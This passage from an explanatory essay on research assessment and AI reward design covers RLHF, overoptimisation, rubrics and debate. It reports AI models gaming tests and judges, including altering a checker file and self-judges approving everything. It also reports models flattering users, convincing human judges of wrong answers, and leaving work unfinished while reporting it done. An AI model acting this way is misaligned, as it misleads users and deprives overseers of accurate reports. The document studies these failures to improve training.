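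### Reforms to research assessment

Many universities and funders have promised to rely less on counts. A group of editors and publishers drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) in 2012 to ask institutions not to judge an article's quality by its journal's impact factor. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a mainly European group that began in 2022, goes further. Its more than 700 members have agreed to base assessment primarily on peer review and to support it with numbers.

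Signing a commitment to reform assessment is easier than changing how committees decide. "Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion" (2025), by B. H. Lim and colleagues, examined 532 promotion policies from 121 countries and found that quantitative criteria remained popular, though not universal. If only one university drops these criteria, its young researchers may be at a disadvantage when they apply to places that still count papers. CoARA tries to solve this by having many institutions change together. Its members have until the end of 2027, or five years after signing, to complete a first round of review, so it is too early to evaluate the results well.

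The United Kingdom's national assessment of university research shows how hard it is to reward what is difficult to measure. The assessment guides about £2 billion of funding a year, and in 2021 it gave 15 per cent of the marks to the research environment. In 2023 the funding bodies proposed raising this to 25 per cent for the 2029 assessment and including research culture. They paused in late 2025 to reconsider, then settled on 20 per cent for "strategy, people and research environment".

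Funders have also changed what applicants submit. A *narrative CV* replaces the list of publications with short descriptions of what the applicant contributed to knowledge, to colleagues and to society. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, now uses one, as do funders in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Narrative CVs let a panel give credit for training students or maintaining a shared data set. But they take longer to read, and they favour people who write well about themselves or use a language model to do it. When Frédérique Bordignon and colleagues reviewed the literature on narrative CVs in 2023, they found mostly opinion pieces and small trials.

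Reforms that replace counts with peer judgment are limited by the low reliability of reviews. This low reliability is the main argument for *partial lotteries*, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. If the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.2, as Forscher and colleagues estimated, a proposal that scores half a point higher than another is on average only a tenth of a point better, so choosing between them by lot loses very little.

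New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for some exploratory grants since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when reviewers can't separate proposals near the funding line, and the British Academy has done so for small grants since 2022. The Academy has reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners, but it had no control group. In a 2020 survey of New Zealand applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for the exploratory grants, but only 40 per cent did for other grants. Applicants who had won were more favourable.

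A lottery might also save applicants time. In 2019, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom used an economic model of contests to argue that scientists competing for scarce grants can waste nearly as much effort on proposals as the grants are worth. If a proposal only has to be good enough to enter the draw, applicants gain nothing by polishing it further. But reviewers still decide which proposals enter, so a bias against unfamiliar methods can exclude the same people as before.

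The draw also creates two groups of researchers who differ only by chance. A funder who follows both for ten years can estimate what the grants achieved, which is very hard when reviewers have picked the winners. She still has to decide which achievements to count.

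## What AI systems learn from checkable and uncheckable tasks

A developer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of responses in every round, so she needs a fast judge and can't wait ten years for results, as a research funder can. A program can check responses against a known correct answer, but when there is no single correct answer, the judge is usually another AI model that predicts what people would think of the response.

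### Training with a verifiable reward

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, call a task verifiable when a developer can measure correctness against a definite truth, as with a mathematics problem or a program she can run. They call it non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. The simplest *verifiable reward* for a response y is

R(y) = 1 if its final answer matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise.

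Suppose the answer to a problem is 42. The developer has the model write eight responses, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program finds the final answer in each response and gives it 1 or 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the other seven responses from each response's own reward. The result is the response's *advantage*. For k responses with rewards r₁ to rₖ, it is

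Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(k − 1).

If two of the eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86, and each wrong one has 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It then repeats the process on new problems.

If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for problems the model solves only some of the time.

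The program checks only the final answer. A response that reaches 42 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning, so training also makes the mistakes more likely. This does little harm over many problems, because the same mistakes will rarely cancel out again. Rewarding flawed reasoning is a bigger problem on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

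### Training on human preferences

There is no answer key for a summary of an article. Developers can instead use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which begins with people comparing responses. The model writes two summaries of the same article and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a *reward model*, which reads a response and gives it a score. The usual formula for turning scores into preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

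P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores imply a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers A. A lead of one point implies 73 per cent, and a lead of three points implies 95 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible under this formula. From then on, the reward model takes the place of the people. It scores each new response, and training proceeds as before with these scores instead of 1 and 0.

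The reward model learns people's mistakes along with their good judgment. If three quarters of raters prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate replies, the model will score the flattering one about 1.1 points higher, which is the natural log of the 3-to-1 odds.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The algorithm then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original ones. The best solution makes the probability of each response proportional to

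(original probability) × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give the flattering reply and the plain one. With β = 1, the trained model gives the flattering reply three times as often as the plain one, which matches the judges' 3-to-1 preference. With β = 0.1, the odds become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, so a moderate preference among the judges leads the model to flatter almost every time. A larger β would prevent this, but the model would also learn less from the judges' good preferences.

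Mittal and colleagues note that many developers drop the penalty on verifiable tasks. The penalty has attracted more interest on non-verifiable tasks because of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without accomplishing the task.

### A system trained both ways

The Chinese company StepFun describes separate rewards for the two kinds of task in *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026), its technical report on a model released in February 2026. For logic puzzles, code and explicit instructions, programs judge responses by fixed rules. For science and mathematics, another AI model decides whether a response is correct. In a trial of 450 training steps, the AI judge worked 2.0 per cent better on average than a standard answer-matching program. A program may reject a correct answer because of how it is written, so StepFun uses an AI judge even for some tasks with a known answer.

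On non-verifiable tasks, StepFun uses a reward model to compare each response with a fixed reference response. The reward is the estimated probability that the new response would win, calculated with the Bradley–Terry model. Under the usual formula, a response that scores three points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95 and one that scores five points above gets 0.99, so a model gains little by raising an already high score.

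StepFun also penalises long responses, and gives no reward to responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent use of languages. Each rule removes a way to impress a judge without doing better work. During the reward model's training, another model looks for cases where the reward model picked the right response for bad reasons, and lowers its reward. StepFun reports that this improved results by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark in an internal trial.

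Verifiable rewards can also reinforce the wrong behavior. A response that is cut off at the maximum length has no final answer to check. Giving it a zero would treat unfinished reasoning as wrong and discourage the model from reasoning at length. StepFun instead gives it the reward that the training system predicts it would have earned. The company reports that training then stayed stable even when a fifth of responses reached the limit.

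### When scores rise and quality falls

Training so hard on a proxy that real quality falls is usually called *overoptimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022). Asking people to assess every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller ones. At first, both reward models' scores for the language model's responses rose. Then the small one's scores kept rising while the large one's fell.

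Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the large model's score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. If a developer samples many responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, the improvement in the large model's score is roughly

d(a − b·d),

where a and b are positive constants. The improvement is greatest at d = a/2b, and at d = a/b it is back to zero. The formula for reinforcement learning is d(a − b·ln d), with different constants, and has the same rise and fall. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the decline. The experiment measured departures from another model's opinion, so it shows how a proxy can fail but not how often people would notice.

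Quality can fall this way only if the very highest scores tend to come from the judge's worst mistakes. Ordinary noise isn't enough, because when quality and error follow independent normal distributions, a higher score always implies higher expected quality, even if much of the score is luck. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains nonsense, and a reward model overrates that response so much that it outscores every response without such nonsense. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 responses will pick one with nonsense about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 responses this rises to 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is almost certain.

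When Mittal and colleagues rewarded small models for responses to which the original model assigned a high probability, the models' performance fell steeply. Long responses tend to be less probable, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so this reward favours short ones. One model solved 63.5 per cent of problems on a mathematics test at its peak, but only 19.6 per cent by the end of training. The same model finished at 66.9 per cent when it was rewarded for correct answers instead.

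Training can also corrupt the judge when a model judges its own responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions while the same model decided whether its responses met each requirement. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a test that a program can mark fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. The same parameters produce the responses and the verdicts, so training changes both, and the model could raise its reward by approving everything. In the same study, however, training with a separate AI judge raised accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points.

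### Convincing mistakes and flattery

People can also be misled by a model trained on their approval. In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge programs for coding problems and answers to questions about long passages. The judges had only a few minutes for each one. The researchers knew which were correct. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

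The trained models sometimes invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests judges wrote. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but judges approved both correct answers and convincing wrong ones, and the wrong ones were apparently easier to learn. Judges with an hour for each answer would probably have caught more mistakes, but they would have cost much more.

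OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, many users complained that the updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. This behavior is called *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

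In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Because the update made several changes at once, OpenAI couldn't be sure how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

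In Prendergast's model of "yes men", an analyst can flatter his manager only if he has some idea of what she thinks. ChatGPT users often reveal their opinion in the question. Someone who describes a new invention with enthusiasm and asks whether to quit a job to sell it has already hinted at the answer that will earn a thumbs-up.

### Passing tests and usable code

Software tests are among the best automatic checks, but they cover only part of what a programmer wants. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with human review in "Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation" (August 2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38 per cent of them, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Common faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. METR estimated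 that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

METR followed this in March 2026 with "Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main". SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems with automated tests to score solutions. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects behind these problems to review AI-written solutions that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. They also rejected some of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate to allow for this.

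The AI systems had only one attempt, without the chance to revise their code after reading a reviewer's comments as a human programmer normally would, so the gap doesn't mean that half of the code was worthless. The systems also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

These studies measure how far tests fall short as a proxy for code quality, but not what models learn from being trained on tests. If a developer rewards a model only for passing tests, the reward doesn't discourage code that is hard to maintain. But a model may also write such code because it doesn't know a project's customs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on tests alone and another on both tests and maintainers' decisions, then compare the code they write.

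### Overselling work that is hard to check

A user who delegates hours of work to an AI system relies heavily on the system's report of what it did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left large tasks unfinished but reported that they were done, played down problems, and sometimes cheated. He saw this mostly on difficult or very large tasks, and on those that a program couldn't easily check.

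In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that a user could interrupt it while it was running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When he asked whether it had really made the change, it said it hadn't.

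Asking a second AI system to review the work helped, but the reviewer was sometimes convinced by the first system's report. Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. When he had a model combine several solutions to a problem, it didn't mention that one of them had got its high score by cheating, but it reported this immediately when he asked. On some kinds of task, he saw cheating in well over half of the attempts.

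Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had done so. This is consistent with the multitask model and the experiments on overoptimisation, but he can't see how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained the models. He also admits that in many of his examples it is unclear whether the model was misleading him or not capable enough. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and he attributes most of the improvement to its ability to handle more text at once.

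The evidence is largely one person's experience, and he used the models in an unusual way, often letting them work alone for long periods on very hard problems. He expects that people who closely supervise an AI system on ordinary programming see much less of this behaviour. He estimates that by April 2027 there is a 70 per cent chance that it will be greatly reduced, and a 45 per cent chance that it will almost disappear, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for these. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can help.

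Researchers have measured some of this behaviour by giving models impossible coding tasks. This makes honesty easy to judge, because any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues quote results from two system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples on an impossible task, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4, although it describes GPT-5.5 as a model that checks its work and keeps going until it has finished. The two companies' figures don't show which model is more honest, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports.

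Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default, but telling it not to cheat reduced its cheating much more. Without that instruction, both models cheated at a rate of 45 per cent. With it, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests that each may be based on only about 40 attempts, so small differences between models mean little.

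These problems persisted in mid-2026. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when it worked on code by itself. Forkast, a news site, reports that METR detected more cheating by one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any other public model it had evaluated. But a more capable model can find more ways to cheat, and METR can count only the cheating it detects.

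### Random and systematic errors

There is also evidence that training can survive a large number of wrong rewards. Suppose a judge reverses each verdict at random with probability e. A response whose correct reward is R (1 or 0) then earns on average

e + (1 − 2e)·R.

With e = 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training pushes in the same direction as before, but more slowly.

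Systematic errors affect training differently from random ones, even when they are equally common. Suppose that on a hard question, 4 per cent of a model's answers are right, 10 per cent are wrong but convincing, and 86 per cent are obviously wrong. One judge reverses 10 per cent of its verdicts at random. The other approves every convincing wrong answer but makes no other mistakes. Each judges 90 per cent of these answers correctly. The table shows where training with each judge would eventually lead if the developer set almost no penalty for moving away from the original model.

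| | Right | Wrong but convincing | Obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 10% | 86% |
| After training with random errors | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After training with systematic errors | 29% | 71% | 0% |

The second judge gives right answers and convincing wrong ones the same reward, so training keeps them in their original ratio of 4 to 10. The model now earns full marks every time, and its share of right answers has risen from 4 to 29 per cent. But the judge's accuracy has fallen from about 90 per cent on the original answers to only 29 per cent on the new ones. A biased judge can therefore make a model both more accurate and more misleading. If the judge scored convincing wrong answers even slightly higher than right ones, the model would eventually give only wrong answers.

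In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested how accurate an AI judge needs to be. They trained small models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using different AI models to judge whether each response met a list of criteria. Three of the strongest available AI models served as the reference. The table shows some results on hard medical questions for trained models with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

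| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference | Score, larger model | Score, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

About a fifth of Gemma 4 26B's verdicts differed from the reference, but no judge led to a higher score for the larger model. Judging 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference models. A developer with a similar task has good reason to try a cheap judge first.

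But the number of errors doesn't predict the outcome well. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge made both models much worse, while a judge that agreed with the reference less often improved them. The larger trained model was also Qwen3 8B, so it was judging itself, as in the experiment by Dash and colleagues. Self-judging can't fully explain the decline, because the smaller model also got much worse with this judge. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smaller model's average response shrank from about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) to about one.

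The errors in this study were ordinary mistakes by real AI judges, so they were probably part random and part systematic. Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test whether the trained models learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses. The reference was also a set of AI models, and if it shares a bias with the training judge, such as scoring long answers higher, the result of that bias will look like an improvement. Responses to the legal and financial questions did grow, from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra length was useful.

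In an earlier study, Plesner and two of the same colleagues reversed the results of coding tests at random. With up to 20 per cent of results wrong, the trained model scored within about one point of a model trained on correct results. Other researchers have found that one family of models improves at mathematics even when its rewards are completely random. Follow-up studies attribute this to a quirk of the training algorithm and to the models having already seen the test questions. An improvement under bad rewards may therefore come from something other than the rewards.

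Averaging the verdicts of AI judges, like averaging those of a human panel, removes only independent errors. Dash and colleagues point out that splitting a verdict into many smaller ones can't fix an AI judge that consistently approves incomplete work. The finding that cheap judges are good enough is therefore compatible with the experiments in which training made answers more misleading. The finding is good evidence that developers don't need to pay to remove every judging mistake, though it is weak evidence about mistakes that a model can learn to cause.

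### Comparison with human workers

Partial measures distort the behaviour of both people and AI systems. A teacher's tasks compete for energy. An AI system doesn't tire, but its tasks compete when a response can earn more reward by giving up something the judge doesn't measure. If a summary scores higher without a warning that half the work is missing, training will tend to remove the warning. People and AI systems also have a reason to please a judge whose opinion they can predict, and they can do this without intending to deceive.

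Rewarding an AI system in training differs from paying a worker. An employer has to offer enough to make the job worth taking, and workers must trust the employer to keep promises. An AI system earns nothing it could save or spend, and it can't resign if a developer changes the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters whether or not anyone promised anything. Developers therefore face fewer constraints on strong incentives than employers do, which makes it easier to use them where they do harm.

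People dislike uncertain pay, so employers have to limit bonuses based on noisy measures. Standard training algorithms maximise the average reward and don't penalise variation in it. A developer can also reduce noise by collecting more responses, but extra responses won't help measure anything the judge doesn't check.

A fixed wage protects unmeasured work when employees already want to do it well. An AI system has no professional training or colleagues to motivate it in this way, though it may have picked up good habits from human writing and earlier training. Developers also try to train honesty directly, but this requires a judge who can recognise dishonesty. Greenblatt reports that such training has not been enough to fix the problems he saw. He would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models pathologically dishonest, but adds that traits that occur together in people may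 not do so in AI systems.

Employers can also give measured and unmeasured duties to different people. StepFun similarly trains separate specialist models, but it then trains a single model on their best responses. A single model can carry habits from one kind of task to another, whether useful ones like careful reasoning or harmful ones like hiding failures.

The biggest difference between AI systems and human workers may be the number of attempts. In the medical experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a training run used about 96,000 responses. If one response in 10,000 exploited a fault in the judge, the model would almost certainly produce several, and each reward would make further such responses more likely. A worker who hands in 200 pieces of work would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding the same fault. Weaknesses that would hardly matter in an annual performance review can therefore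 shape an AI system's behaviour.

Developers have a large advantage over employers because they can run the same model again. OpenAI could bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o, but a company can't undo the changes in an employee. Developers can measure the effect of an instruction not to cheat by giving identical copies of a model the same task with and without the instruction. They can also train copies of a model with different judges and compare the results.

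Identical copies of a model are less useful for getting independent opinions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same parameters and training data are likely to make correlated mistakes, which may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers are used to finding. A hundred copies of a model may all approve the same faulty report. Rerunning a model also helps only if somebody can eventually tell which run went better. OpenAI could compare two versions of GPT-4o because users soon noticed the flattery, but someone who follows a model's bad career advice may never find out that it was bad.

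## Methods for training AI on hard-to-judge tasks

Developers have four main ways to improve models on hard-to-judge tasks. They can split quality into criteria that are easier to judge, reward the model for resembling good examples, help the judge, or train the model on easier tasks and hope it also improves on the hard ones.

### Splitting quality into criteria

A *rubric* is a list of separate criteria by which a judge scores a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists as a training reward. For each prompt, a person or an AI model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. An AI judge then decides which criteria a response meets, and a program combines the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

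R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight. A negative weight marks a fault to avoid, and a total below zero counts as zero. A verifiable reward is the special case with only one criterion, that the answer is correct.

The method relies on each criterion being easier to judge than the whole response. Plesner and colleagues have a little evidence for this from their medical questions. Two experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on single criteria and found no mistakes, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 6 per cent.

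Training on rubrics clearly raises rubric scores. Plesner and colleagues found that, averaged over medical, legal and financial questions, the cheap judge Gemma 4 26B gave 95 per cent of the improvement that the best judge tested gave. They picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose a judge in advance should expect somewhat less. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which training on a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than training on either alone.

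A response can meet every criterion and still be poor. Suppose a woman describes her invention and asks whether to quit her job to sell it. One response is a long list of general advice. Another is advice to keep her job, because a large shop already sells the same product for half her price.

| Criterion | Weight | Long list | Short warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says how much she should save first | 3 | Yes | No |
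| Suggests testing demand before she quits | 4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions patents | 2 | Yes | No |
| Is polite | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Promises that the invention will succeed | −5 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.1** |

The long list leaves out the fact that should decide the question, but it still gets full marks because whoever wrote the rubric didn't know about the rival product. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because every verdict in the table is correct.

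*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this failure in practice. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. According to the study, a model can meet more of the listed criteria while becoming less precise, relevant or concise, which is the multitask problem within a single response. Using a stronger judge reduced the preference for the original model but didn't eliminate it. The judges working without a rubric were also AI models, so they may have had their own biases.

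A response can also make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The long list would still score 0.6 without the advice to test demand. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets every criterion in a group. This prevents easy criteria from making up for an important one, but the model has little to learn from if few responses meet a whole group.

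Dash and colleagues worked out when a checklist gives a better training signal than a single overall verdict. The variance of one yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4, and averaging K independent verdicts lowers that limit to 1/(4K). A checklist therefore reduces noise, but it also gives partial credit to responses that fail.

Suppose an overall judge wrongly approves 20 per cent of failed responses, so its mean squared error on them is 0.2. A checklist judge gets 90 per cent of individual verdicts right. If a failed response meets a share m of the criteria, the checklist's mean squared error is at most

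(0.1 + 0.8m)² + 1/(4K).

With ten criteria, this is below 0.2 only if the response meets less than about 40 per cent of them. With 100 criteria, the limit rises only to 43 per cent. A checklist is therefore least reliable on responses that meet most of the requirements and still fail. These responses become more common as a model improves. Partial credit is more useful early in training, when no response meets every requirement and a strict judge would give every response zero.

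Developers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice. To detect exploitation, the researchers score the model's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then count the criteria that only the training judge accepts. This detects a judge's mistakes but not a criterion missing from the rubric, since both judges would give the long list above full marks.

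*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. For example, a developer could ask a model for bad answers that score well on a draft rubric, then add criteria to exclude them. The developer would still have to recognise that the answers were bad.

### Matching human examples

People can often produce good work without being able to list what makes it good. Programmers prefer bug fixes that change only the faulty lines, and they have published thousands of them. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses human examples like these alongside a verifiable reward.

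One method trains two models together. The first writes a code fix, and the second, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a human wrote it. The reward is D if the fix passes the tests and 0 if it fails, however human it looks.

Damani and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator as the first model changed. If a feature appears in a share h of human fixes and a share g of the model's working fixes, the best possible discriminator that sees only this feature gives

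D = h / (h + g).

Suppose humans rewrite a whole function in 5 per cent of their fixes, and the model does so in 80 per cent. A rewrite then earns 0.05/0.85 ≈ 0.06, and a small edit earns 0.95/1.15 ≈ 0.83. Training leads the model to make more small edits until it makes them as often as humans do. Both kinds of fix then earn 0.5.

On 500 test problems, the method raised the share of successful fixes from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the edits small. Training on the tests alone achieved similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against its instructions. Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits without improving accuracy. The size of a programmer's change is visible in the examples, but the reason it was correct must be inferred.

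Human examples can also make up for a bad test. In another experiment, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could alter the file that checked its answers. Models trained on the test alone cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1 per cent and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

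Cheating briefly became common early in training, then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model. Another AI model wrote the examples for this experiment, and a tenth of them contained cheating, so the examples don't have to be perfect. But the formula implies that if cheating were as common in the examples as in the model's own work, the discriminator couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

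Stories can't be checked with a test, so Damani and colleagues used an AI judge that compared each story with a human one. The model's win rate against the human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human stories.

The discriminator can also use irrelevant differences. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. The researchers avoided this by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead, so they had to decide in advance which qualities mattered.

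A developer also has to know which examples are worth imitating. That is fairly easy with bug fixes, because they pass or fail tests. But she might collect a thousand examples of researchers choosing a research question without knowing which choices were wise, and a model trained on them would learn to choose only as well as a typical researcher.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

Some long answers have no automatic check but do have a reference answer, such as a published proof. A developer can use it without comparing it with anything the model writes. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had a model write out its reasoning, then calculated how probable the model considered the reference answer after that reasoning. The reward is

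R = log P(reference answer | question, reasoning).

Reasoning that makes the reference answer easier to predict therefore earns more.

The logarithm matters for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning raises each probability to 0.55, the probability of the whole answer is still only about 10⁻²⁶. A reward equal to the probability would barely change, but a reward equal to its logarithm would rise from −69.3 to −59.8.

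A small Qwen model that always wrote its most probable next token solved 21.2 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems before training, 55.9 per cent after training on right-or-wrong rewards, and 56.8 per cent after training on log-likelihood. When the trained models instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the one trained on log-likelihood solved 44.2 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

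On long answers, the method only matched ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference answer directly from the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the reference answers better. On proofs, the Qwen model reached a perplexity of 2.77 with either method.

The model had almost stopped reasoning. On the same proofs, the average length of a Llama model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, so the training did little more than fine-tuning would have done. Penalising short reasoning prevented the collapse, but the model then predicted the answers less well. The researchers don't know why the collapse happens. Shorter reasoning went with better predictions at the start of training, which may be part of the reason, since it would have pushed the model towards brevity. An earlier study by other researchers eventually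 beat fine-tuning on long answers with a similar reward, but it trained for about ten times as long.

Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of quality here. A valid proof that takes a different route may look nothing like the published one, and a model that is more likely to take that route will give the published proof a low probability.

### Critiques

A developer can try to improve the judge instead of finding another source of rewards. Leike described an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a language model. The critiques helped with summaries by both humans and AI, including some in which a human had planted a subtle flaw.

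Experimenters can test whether assistance helps judges evaluate hard-to-judge work by planting flaws in it. The experimenter adds a flaw to a real response and shows each judge either the original or the altered version, with or without assistance. Since she knows where the flaw is, she can count how often judges find it. A member of Leike's audience objected that an assistant might recognise signs that someone had altered the text without understanding the flaw. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

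*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes from earlier research that critics can also invent problems. Suppose that 10 of 100 summaries are flawed, and a critic flags 80 per cent of the flawed summaries and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings are correct. A judge who trusts every warning will reject 18 sound summaries, so the critic is useful only if the judge can check its warnings.

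### Debate

In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping a judge by having two AI systems debate. The systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

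"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can then check a single fact about passports instead of comparing the destinations in every respect.

The same idea could work for arguments that are too long for the judge to read. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. Each states their result after step 512. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half, and if they disagree, it is in the first. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

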